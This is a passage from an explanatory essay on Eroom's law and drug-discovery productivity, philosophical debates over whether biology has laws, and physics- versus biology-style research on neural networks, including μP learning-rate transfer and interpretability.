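This is a fall of only about 7% a year, but over 60 years it compounds to a factor of about 100 (2^(60/9)), so a budget that produced 100 drugs in 1950 would have produced one in 2010. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug rose.

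Researchers' tools improved over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes for the decline. First, a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Second, regulators tend to add requirements after each safety scandal and rarely remove any. Third, profitable companies hired more people and started more projects without checking whether these paid off. Fourth, companies overestimated how much molecular knowledge and fast screening would improve a drug's chances of working in patients.

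Only the last of these is about the value of molecular understanding, so we can't tell from Eroom's law how much that understanding helped. If better science made research five times as productive, while competition and stricter trials made each approval 500 times as expensive, the result would be the same hundredfold decline. Eroom's law is also based on a count that gives every approval equal weight, although the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 mattered far more than most new drugs. Some of the decline is a side effect of past success. Cheap generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, which is good for patients but leaves less room for new products.

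### Starting from a target or from an effect

A fairer test compares methods of drug discovery that faced the same regulators and competitors. In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they believe contributes to a disease. They test many compounds for ones that bind to or block it, improve the best ones chemically, and only then try them in animals and people. In effect-based discovery, usually called phenotypic screening, researchers test compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful change, such as dead bacteria or lower blood pressure. They may not learn which molecule the compound acts on until years later.

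David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008, focusing on first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did. Of the 50 first-in-class drugs that were small molecules, 28 came from effect-based screening and only 17 from target-based work, although the industry had concentrated on targets during this period. In 2014 Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann of the drug company Novartis extended the period to 2013 and found that target-based work had produced more first-in-class drugs than effect-based screening.

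| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules from target-based work | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules from effect-based screening | 28 | 8 |
| Small molecules developed from compounds with known effects | Not a separate group | 25 |
| Biologics, such as antibodies | 25 | 33 |

The totals differ partly because of biologics, which are mostly proteins that companies design for a known target. Eder and colleagues included biologics in their total of 78 target-based drugs, but Swinney and Anthony left them out. Including them would have given Swinney and Anthony 42 target-based drugs, compared with 28 from phenotypic screening.

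The two teams also defined effect-based screening differently. Eder and colleagues included only drugs found by testing a large number of compounds without a target in mind, and put drugs that began with a compound of known effect in a separate group. The two teams must also have classified some of the same drugs differently. Eder and colleagues' longer period added about 30 small molecules, but they counted 28 more target-based ones than Swinney and Anthony did, and it is unlikely that nearly all the additions were target-based.

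The choice of period matters because drugs take a long time to develop. Eder and colleagues found a median of 20 years from the first idea to approval for target-based drugs and 25 years for the others. Companies did not have the techniques for target-based work until around 1985, so many drugs approved in 1999 came from research that began before this approach was practical.

Both teams counted successful drugs but not attempts, so they could not compare success rates, and their results are weak evidence about which method is better. Swinney and Anthony's figures for follower drugs, which resemble existing ones, are more informative. Of 164 followers, 83 came from target-based work and 30 from effect-based screening. By the time a company develops a follower, an earlier drug has shown that acting on the target helps patients, and the remaining problem is mostly chemistry. Target-based methods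 solve that problem well but are less reliable when nobody yet knows whether the target matters.

### How well laboratory models predict patients

Researchers use laboratory models, such as isolated proteins, cultured cells or sick mice, to decide which compounds to test in people. Scannell and Bosley call a model's quality its predictive validity and measure it as the correlation ρ between compounds' scores in the model and their performance in patients.

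Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the average. A compound that scores *y* in the laboratory will then, on average, perform in patients at

expected performance = ρy

Screening more compounds lets a company require a higher *y*. A compound must score at least 3.09 to be in the top thousandth, 3.72 for the top ten-thousandth and 4.26 for the top hundred-thousandth. The table shows how a compound at each cutoff should perform in patients.

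| Correlation ρ | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| 0.6 | 1.85 | 2.23 | 2.56 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening ten times as many compounds, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. A company that switches to a faster but slightly less realistic test can therefore end up worse off. According to Scannell and Bosley, few drug researchers would notice a change of 0.1 in a model's predictive validity.

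Adding more tests does not easily make up for poor ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of compounds would succeed in patients and each laboratory test passes the top tenth. With one test that correlates 0.9 with patient outcomes, a company screens 14 compounds for every good one it finds. With three tests that each correlate 0.6 with patient outcomes and with one another, it screens 70, and a larger share of the compounds that pass would fail in patients. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with patient outcomes.

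Scannell and Bosley suspect that predictive validity has fallen because the best models led to good drugs and were then no longer needed. Infected animals were good models for testing antibiotics, as were animals with high blood pressure for testing drugs to lower it. The resulting drugs are now cheap, so companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it never leads to a drug that would make it unnecessary. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also tried many compounds directly on patients, which was highly predictive but would horrify people today.

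This could explain why output fell while tools got much better, but Scannell and Bosley present it as a hypothesis. Measuring a model's predictive validity precisely would require giving patients many compounds, including ones the model had rejected. The calculation shows that a small decline in predictive validity could have cancelled out the gains in speed, but nobody has established that such a decline took place.

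### Imatinib and the cystic fibrosis drugs

Some target-based drugs have been very successful. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cells of people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Others later found that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, which joined two genes. The combined gene produces an enzyme that is always active and makes white blood cells multiply. Chemists at the company that became Novartis developed imatinib, which blocks this enzyme, and the FDA approved it in 2001. In the main trial, about 83% of the patients assigned to imatinib were still alive after ten years. Before imatinib, the disease killed most patients within several years unless they had a successful bone marrow transplant.

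Cystic fibrosis also has a single genetic cause. Patients have two faulty copies of the gene for CFTR, a protein that lets chloride out of cells, and thick mucus builds up in their lungs. Geneticists identified the gene in 1989. The first drug to act on the protein itself, ivacaftor, arrived in 2012 but helped only a small minority of patients. In 2019 the FDA approved a combination of three drugs that suits about 90% of patients. In a trial, it raised a standard measure of lung function by about 14 percentage points compared with a placebo.

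The search for ivacaftor combined elements of both categories. Researchers knew the target, but they tested more than 200,000 compounds on living cells with faulty CFTR and looked for ones that restored the flow of ions. They then checked the best compounds in airway cells from patients. Knowing the gene helped partly because it let them build a laboratory model with high predictive validity.

These two diseases are unusually favourable cases, because in each a fault in one protein causes most of the harm. Even so, 41 years passed between the discovery of the abnormal chromosome and the approval of imatinib, and 30 between the discovery of the CFTR gene and a drug for most patients.

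### Genetic support for targets

Most diseases have no single cause, but human genetics can still help researchers choose a target. If people with a variant that affects a protein are more or less likely to get a disease, the protein probably contributes to that disease in humans, and not only in mice. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 combinations of a target and a disease that companies had worked on. They counted a combination as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated

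relative success = (success rate with genetic support) / (success rate without it)

From the first human trials to approval, the relative success was 2.6. It was 3.7 when the genetic evidence came from a catalogue of mainly single-gene disorders, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. Variants with small effects were as useful as those with large ones. This makes sense because a drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common variant does. For example, common variants near the gene for the protein that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a lot.

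About 10% of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. Only about 5% of programmes have genetic support, and these are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, which implies success rates of roughly 24% with support and 9% without it. Most genetically supported programmes therefore still fail. If every programme had support and cost the same as now, the industry would get about 2.4 times as many drugs for its money. At the rate of Eroom's law, this would undo about 11 of the 60 years of decline.

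The evidence is also mostly retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that such studies did not select programmes inspired by genetic findings, so the benefit of starting from genetics remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, partly addressed this by checking whether earlier genetic findings predicted later approvals. They did for single-gene disorders, where researchers can be most confident about which gene is responsible.

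A genetic link is much less useful as a source of new targets. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes known from single-gene forms of the disease. Large surveys of common variants had identified 862 genes, but approved drugs act on only 7 of them, including the same 4. More of the 862 may become targets later. Programmes that started from genetic evidence took an average of 21 years to go from the genetic discovery to approval, so it is too early to judge most discoveries made since the Human Genome Project.

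### The recovery after 2010

In 2020, Michael Ringel and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and productivity had begun to rise. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, the FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 from 2018 to 2024. In 2025 it approved 46.

Spending grew too, but apparently more slowly. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports that research spending rose by 26% to 28% from 2008 to 2019. That figure is adjusted for medical prices, which tend to rise faster than other prices, so the increase is probably larger by the measure used for Eroom's law.

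Companies' costs per drug are still rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market at 20 large companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Adjusted for general inflation, the cost rose by about half, whereas under Eroom's law it would have more than tripled. The companies' expected return on research was 7.0% in 2025, but 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments.

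Better molecular understanding probably explains part of the recovery. Scannell writes that genetic methods now let researchers identify patients who share the same fault and build good laboratory models of it, especially for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. According to the FDA, half of the new drugs in 2025 had a special status for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, so each new drug can help fewer people on average. US law also gives companies tax credits and extra protection from competition for such drugs, and trials for rare diseases are often smaller. The recovery, like the decline, is therefore an imperfect measure of scientific understanding.

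### Drugs designed with AI

Many companies now use AI to choose targets and design molecules. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. This was well above the historical average. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual figure. Only ten drugs had finished phase 2, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

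We would expect this pattern if AI mainly improves the chemistry. Scannell argues that AI has advanced most in areas such as protein structure prediction, which rarely address the slowest steps in developing a drug. Good training data are scarce for poorly understood diseases for the same reason that good laboratory models are scarce.

Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, likewise expects AI to produce more drug candidates than the industry can test in patients. The number of drugs in development had already roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, though a change in data collection probably inflated the 2025 figure. Annual approvals only about doubled over the same period. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, September 2026) concluded that results had not caught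 up with the industry's rhetoric.

Individual drugs found with AI have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The groups were small, so larger trials will have to confirm the benefit. Recursion found a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain by using AI to analyse images of cells, a form of effect-based screening. It abandoned the drug in 2025 after longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

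Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that researchers designed with physical simulations and machine learning, succeeded in two large phase 3 trials in 2025. Its target, the enzyme TYK2, was already well established. People with genetic variants that weaken the enzyme are less likely to develop psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA had approved another drug that blocks it.

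## Whether biology has laws

Most generalisations in biology have exceptions. For example, a result that holds in mice often fails in patients. Some philosophers conclude that biology has no laws. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, divides generalisations about living things into two groups. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, such as the fact that animals obey Newton's laws of motion. The rest describe outcomes of evolution, which could have been different and may still change. Beatty assumes that nature must somehow require a law to be true, and therefore concludes that no law is distinctively biological.

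Philosophers often illustrate this idea of a law with two spheres. No solid sphere of uranium-235 is 100 metres across, because a nuclear chain reaction would destroy it long before it grew that large. There may be no gold sphere of that size either, but no law rules one out. Beatty thinks biological generalisations are like the claim that no gold sphere is that large.

One of his examples is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that helps cells get energy from food. These reactions occur when the right enzymes are present, which is a fact of chemistry. The claim that organisms which use oxygen carry out all eight is biological, and it has exceptions, since some organisms take a shortcut that bypasses two of the steps.

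Another example is Mendel's first law. Sexually reproducing organisms have two copies of most genes and put one in each egg or sperm. According to the law, each copy ends up in half of the eggs or sperm, but some genes get into more than half. The process that divides up the copies is itself under genetic control, so it evolved. Suppose that a gene has two versions, A and a, with frequencies *p* and *q*, and that organisms mate at random. A fraction *p*² of them will have two copies of A, and 2*pq* will have one of each. If the mixed individuals pass on A with probability *k*, its frequency in the next generation is

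p′ = p² + 2pqk

If *k* is ½, this equals *p*, so the frequency stays the same unless selection, mutation, migration or chance changes it. This result is part of the Hardy–Weinberg law, a basic principle of evolutionary theory. If *k* is 0.9, a version that starts at 10% rises to 17% in one generation. The Hardy–Weinberg law therefore depends on a fair division that evolved and could be lost through further evolution.

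Beatty also argues that evolution can produce different outcomes from the same starting point under the same pressures, because mutations are random and several solutions may work equally well. According to Bergmann's rule, warm-blooded animals of the same species tend to be larger in colder places. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape has four times the surface area but eight times the volume, so it loses heat more slowly for its size. But animals can also keep warm by growing thicker fur or burrowing, and the rule has many exceptions.

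One could try to make such rules exact by specifying all the relevant genes and surroundings. Beatty accepts that this might produce a law, but says it would describe a chain of chemical reactions and so belong to chemistry. This makes his thesis hard to refute, because he can assign any necessary truth about organisms to another science.

*Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample from viruses. According to a theory by Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug, the protein shell of a spherical virus has 60T subunits, where T = m² + mn + n² and *m* and *n* are whole numbers. A shell can have 60, 180 or 240 subunits, but not 120. The paper calls this a distinctly biological law, even if it is an accident that spherical viruses exist. Beatty could reply that the formula is geometry. Viruses also don't always follow it. The shell of the monkey virus SV40 has the layout for 420 subunits but contains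 only 360.

### Necessity, stability and intervention

In *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (1997) agrees with Beatty that evolution has no empirical laws. But he argues that a contingent rule points to a further statement that may not be contingent. For example, if certain conditions caused organisms to follow Mendel's law, then whenever those conditions occur, the law should hold afterwards.

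Sober also counts mathematical truths about evolution as laws. The equation for *p*′ is an example, because evolution can change *k* but cannot make the equation false. Beatty would call the equation mathematics, so this part of the dispute is largely about what the word "law" means.

Beatty and Sober disagree more substantially about what to infer from biologists' frequent debates over how widely a mechanism applies, such as how many genes are regulated like those in the lac operon. Beatty takes these debates as a sign that biologists do not expect universal laws. Sober replies that physicists ask similar questions. Gravity alone explains the fall of a bowling ball quite well, but air resistance matters a great deal for a feather, and nobody concludes from this that physics has no laws.

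Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, objects that Sober's phrase "certain conditions" leaves too much unstated. The conditions include the mutations that happened to be available, all the selection pressures and the effects of chance, and a small difference in any of them might change the result. A statement that listed them all might be necessarily true, but it would be hard to write down or use.

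In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell (2000) treats lawfulness as a matter of degree. She points out that physical laws depend on conditions too. Galileo's law of falling bodies gives the right acceleration only because the Earth has the mass it does. On the Moon, objects accelerate about a sixth as fast. Conservation of mass fails in nuclear reactions, yet chemists use it every day. On her view, generalisations differ in how stable their conditions are and how strongly they determine the outcome. Mendel's law depends on less stable conditions than Galileo's, but is much more dependable than "all the coins in this pocket are copper".

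Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, thinks that stability is not enough for explanation. The background radiation in every region of space has an extremely stable temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. But heating one region would not heat the others, so the temperature of one does not explain the temperature of another. Both are effects of conditions in the early universe. In his view, a generalisation explains something only if it would still hold if someone intervened to change one of the quantities it relates. It need not hold under every intervention. For example, the force of a spring is proportional to how far one stretches it, and this explains the force even though the relationship fails if one stretches the spring too far.

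Mendel's law meets this condition. Suppose that individuals with two copies of version a have a fraction *s* fewer offspring than the others. If the law holds, the frequency of a changes in one generation by

Δq = −s p q² / (1 − s q²)

If *q* is 0.5, the frequency falls by about 1.3 percentage points when *s* is 0.1 and by about 2.6 when *s* is 0.2. These answers are correct only if organisms still divide their genes fairly when *s* changes, as they usually do. Some genes in other populations are exceptions to the law, and fair division itself evolved, but neither fact affects the answers.

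Woodward takes an example of two biological statements from the philosopher Kenneth Waters. One is that major arteries contain a lot of elastin, a stretchy protein, and the other is that vessels with a lot of elastin expand when more blood enters them. The first is about what evolution happened to produce. The second is about how a certain kind of vessel behaves, and it would remain true if such vessels became rare. Beatty's argument is much stronger against statements of the first kind.

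### Explaining with mechanisms and constraints

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) think that molecular biologists and neuroscientists have little use for universal laws. These scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism: the parts, what each does, and how each stage leads to the next. The account of how lactose switches on the lac operon is an example. If a biologist cannot say how one stage produces the next, the explanation has a gap.

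Machamer and colleagues cite the binding of proteins to DNA as a process that no law describes. Garcia and Phillips later tested a formula for repression that weakens this example, because one equation covers several operators, although researchers have to measure the binding energy for each.

A description of parts and activities may also not be enough without mathematics. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley (2017), in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, discuss the daily rhythms of cells, in which genes and proteins activate and inhibit one another. A diagram can show these influences, but biologists need equations to tell whether the molecules' levels will keep rising and falling or settle down. The equations still describe a mechanism, so they extend the mechanistic account without contradicting it.

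Exact adaptation in bacteria is a harder case for that account. A description of *E. coli*'s receptors and enzymes explains how this bacterium adapts, but not why unrelated organisms and machines that adapt exactly are organised in a similar way. Brigandt and colleagues explain this similarity with the proof that robust, perfect adaptation requires integral feedback, at least in linear systems. The proof leaves out the parts because it applies whatever they are. A biologist still needs the mechanism to predict what will happen if a particular enzyme fails.

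Green (2015) argues in *Revisiting generality in the life sciences* that distinguishing types of generality can reconcile the two sides. One type comes from constraints on what is possible. Galileo noticed that if an animal doubles in length without changing shape, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-sectional area of its bones only fourfold. Each square centimetre of bone then carries twice the load, so very large animals need disproportionately thick bones, regardless of how they evolved.

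Such constraints belong in Beatty's first group because they are mathematics or physics. But biologists have to discover which of them matter for a given organism, since gravity is a major constraint on elephants and hardly affects insects. Many useful generalisations also combine a constraint with something that evolved. The bacterial growth law λ = kR follows from the constraint that ribosomes must make all of a cell's protein, but the speed of the ribosomes, k, is a product of evolution.

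### Twelve populations of bacteria

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would have a different ending every time it was replayed. Richard Lenski began a small test of this idea in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The populations have now passed 75,000 generations. Because they share an ancestor and live in the same conditions, they are a good test of Beatty's claim that the same pressures can lead to different outcomes.

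Much of their evolution was similar. All 12 populations evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and after 50,000 generations they grew roughly 70% faster than the ancestor in direct competition. In the populations with normal mutation rates, about half of the mutations that changed a protein were in only about 2% of the genes. The exact changes to the DNA usually differed, so the improvement in growth, and to some extent the genes involved, would have been much easier to predict than the mutations.

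The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. Only one of the 12 populations has evolved the ability to live on it, after about 31,500 generations, although citrate would give all of them a large extra supply of food.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski investigated this by reviving frozen samples of the successful population and letting them evolve again. Some cultures evolved citrate use again, but only those started from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made the change more likely. The decisive mutation placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a promoter that is active when oxygen is present.

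In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained dozens of citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations, by leaving bacteria for long periods with citrate as the main food. They argued that the trait had been rare because of Lenski's conditions, not because it required an unusual history. Their result shows that citrate use is not inherently improbable for *E. coli*. It doesn't explain why only one of Lenski's 12 populations evolved the trait under the same conditions, a difference Beatty would expect. The repeated outcomes are evidence that Beatty's thesis should be treated as a matter of degree, as he allows, although they come from one species in a very simple environment.

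### The genetic code as a frozen accident

The genetic code is one of the broadest generalisations in biology. Crick (1968), in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, proposed that the code at first covered only a few amino acids and gained others when they were useful, until it "became frozen in its present form". By then, changing the meaning of one triplet would have altered many proteins, and some of the changes would almost certainly have been harmful. On this view, the code is nearly universal because organisms inherited it and could not easily change it, even if another code would have worked as well.

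The assignments are not completely arbitrary, though. If a mutation changes the first base of CUU, the new triplet stands for a different amino acid, but one that avoids water, as the original does. Such a mistake often does less damage than replacing an amino acid with a very different one. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst measured how well the whole code limits errors. They calculated

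cost = average of (w − w′)²

over all possible changes of one base, where *w* and *w*′ measure how strongly the old and new amino acids attract water. They compared the real code with a million alternatives, keeping the same sets of triplets but randomly changing which amino acid each set stood for. When they gave more weight to the mistakes that cells make most often, only one of the million alternatives had a lower cost.

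This is strong evidence against a purely random code, but the exact figure depends on how mistakes are weighted. If all mistakes count equally, roughly one alternative in 10,000 does better. The real code is also far from the best possible. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 sets of triplets, so if one in a million is better, more than two trillion codes are better.

Natural selection may have favored a genetic code that limits errors. This property could also be a side effect of how the code grew, if new amino acids took over triplets from chemically similar ones. Nunes Palmeira, Pomiankowski and Lane contrast Crick's account with that of Carl Woese, who thought that weak chemical attractions influenced early translation. Researchers have not settled how much each process contributed.

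Engineers have shown that organisms can live without the full code. In 2025 researchers reported a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 57 of the 64 triplets. They avoided the problem Crick described by rewriting the bacterium's genes without the other seven. In an earlier strain, researchers gave some of the unused triplets new meanings.

The code is therefore contingent, yet biologists can use it to predict the sequences of proteins in organisms that nobody has studied. Organisms share the code because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so there is no reason to expect the same code in life that began separately on another planet. Galileo's argument about bones would still apply there. If the code is hard to change because each triplet affects many proteins, changes should be easier in small genomes. Many of the known variants are in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with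 energy and have a little DNA of their own. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins, and there UGA stands for the amino acid tryptophan instead of marking the end of a protein. Genome size does not explain every exception, though, since some yeasts with thousands of genes translate CUG as serine instead of leucine.

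## Physics-style and biology-style research on neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks disagree about how much to imitate physics and how much to imitate biology. Chris Olah of Anthropic has long favoured biology. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, he compares a trained network to an alien organism, and the researchers who look inside it to anatomists performing the first dissections. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. *The limited upside of interpretability* quotes Olah as saying that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics".

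Simon and colleagues think that a physics of neural networks is emerging too, and call it learning mechanics. It would be a mathematical theory of how networks train that predicts averages over many weights and examples without explaining each part. They describe interpretability as the biology of neural networks and want it to work together with learning mechanics. For example, the theory might show when interpretability researchers can safely assume that a concept is in a few parts of a network.

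PIRAMID, a research group that the organisation Principles of Intelligence set up in 2026, wants to base interpretability on statistical physics. Every interpretability method treats some of a network's structure as meaningful and the rest as noise, and the group thinks researchers need a theory to distinguish the two. It also plans to train networks on artificial data whose hidden structure it knows, and check whether interpretability methods recover that structure.

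Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that current work amounts to understanding minds. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he calls interpretability a foundation for a possible science of artificial minds, but says that most AI engineers have given up on building one and instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He would be more impressed if researchers could write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does, or predict a network's strange failures before anyone observed them.

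Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, prefers to work from the top down. He and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems, and that researchers are unlikely to reduce their behaviour to a short account of their parts. Hendrycks had helped develop an alternative, representation engineering. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and record the activity of many neurons at once. The average difference between the two sets of recordings is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the neurons. Adding the honesty pattern to the neurons' activity while the model runs can make its answers more honest.

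The method often works, but a direction may not have a fixed meaning. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. It also reports two directions that each produced one task on their own but an unrelated third task when added together.

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a more general case for studying networks coarsely. It argues that we can find out exactly what some complex systems will do only by running them, and cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up. A reader replied that detailed knowledge can still support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict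 that it will win.

### Learning rates that transfer between networks

The most useful result in learning mechanics so far concerns the learning rate, η, which sets how much the weights change at each step of training. Training is slow if the rate is too low and fails if it is too high. Developers can find a good value for a small network by trying several, but they cannot afford to do this for the largest networks. With standard methods, they also cannot copy the value from a small network to a large one. In one experiment in Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, rose from 256 to 8,192.

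A very simple network shows why. Suppose it has one layer of *n* neurons and takes a single number *x* as input. Each neuron multiplies *x* by a weight *u*, and a second weight *v* carries the result to the output. Adding up the contributions of all the neurons gives

f(x) = (Σ uv) x

In the standard method, the weights start out random, with a typical size of 1 for *u* and 1/√*n* for *v*. The products *uv* have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 at any width. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θ*u* to each *v* and θ*v* to each *u*, where θ depends on the input and the error. The sum in brackets becomes

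(1 + θ²) Σ uv + θ Σ u² + θ Σ v²

The terms *u*² are all positive, so they don't cancel, and their sum is about *n*. So the step changes the output by about 256θ*x* in the narrow network and 8,192θ*x* in the wide one. Dividing the learning rate by *n* would keep this change from growing with width, but the weights *u* would then hardly change, and a wide network would learn almost nothing new in its first layer.

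Yang, Hu and colleagues solve this by giving each layer its own scale, a scheme called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. In this example, *v* starts with a typical size of 1/*n* and has a learning rate of η/*n*, while *u* has a learning rate of η*n*. When η is 1, the two large terms become θ Σ *u*²/*n* and θ*n* Σ *v*². Each is about θ, so the step changes the output by about 2θ*x* at any width. The same value of η should then suit narrow and wide networks.

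Most language models are trained with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With Adam, the rule for the weights between hidden layers is to divide the learning rate by *m* when the network becomes *m* times wider. A rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192.

Yang and colleagues tested the method by tuning a model with 40 million weights and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the same-sized version of GPT-3, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model. This is quantitative prediction of a new case, and it gives developers some control over training. However, the theory applies to changes in a network's width, and the evidence that settings also transfer between networks with different numbers of layers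 was only experimental. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its data do not transfer.

The mathematical argument is also incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width increases, but only for linear networks.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the rule works in language models partly for a different reason. The rule assumes that changes to the weights line up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In a network 16 times as wide, each change should therefore be a quarter as large relative to the existing weights. Kosson and colleagues measured this factor and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width,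 so after the start of training the relative changes should be the same size in narrow and wide networks.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, can make them so. If λ is its strength, then once the weights have settled at a steady size,

relative size of each change ∝ √(ηλ)

If developers multiply λ by *m* when they divide η by *m*, the product stays the same and the learning rate transfers well. Without this adjustment, it transfers badly in long training runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps mainly by keeping the first steps small, and they could get most of the benefit by gradually raising the learning rate at the start. As with the lac repressor formula, a correct prediction did not show that the assumptions behind it were true.

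A rule without a theory has since done better at a larger scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights at several learning rates and fitted a curve to the best ones:

best η ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35)

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling *N* lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling *D* lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and at both sizes the model with the fitted rate did clearly better on tests of knowledge than the one that used an extended version of μP. The fitted curve is a physics-style regularity too, but nobody has derived its exponents, so there is no theory to predict where it will fail.

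Accounts conflict on how much developers use μP. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose published recipes used variants of it, and note signs of similar methods in Grok-2 and Llama 4. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, calls μP the notable exception in a field with few practical results. But it also reports comments from engineers that theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models, and points out that the same rules can be found by experiment or from simple examples.

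### Other regularities in training

Learning mechanics has other quantitative results, including scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. Another concerns the sharpness of the error, *s*, which measures how steeply the error curves as the weights change. Near a minimum, the error in the steepest direction is roughly ½*sw*², where *w* is the distance from the minimum. One step of training then changes *w* to

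w − ηsw = (1 − ηs) w

If *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, and training did not fail. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness would level off at about 200. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they can fully explain why it rises only for simplified networks.

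None of these results explains what a particular network has learned. *Quick Paper Review* objects that learning mechanics is not meant to find the algorithms inside a network, so it could not be used to check whether a given model is safe.

### Tracing one answer through a model

Biology-style researchers try to find those algorithms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, produced particular answers. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to the next word.

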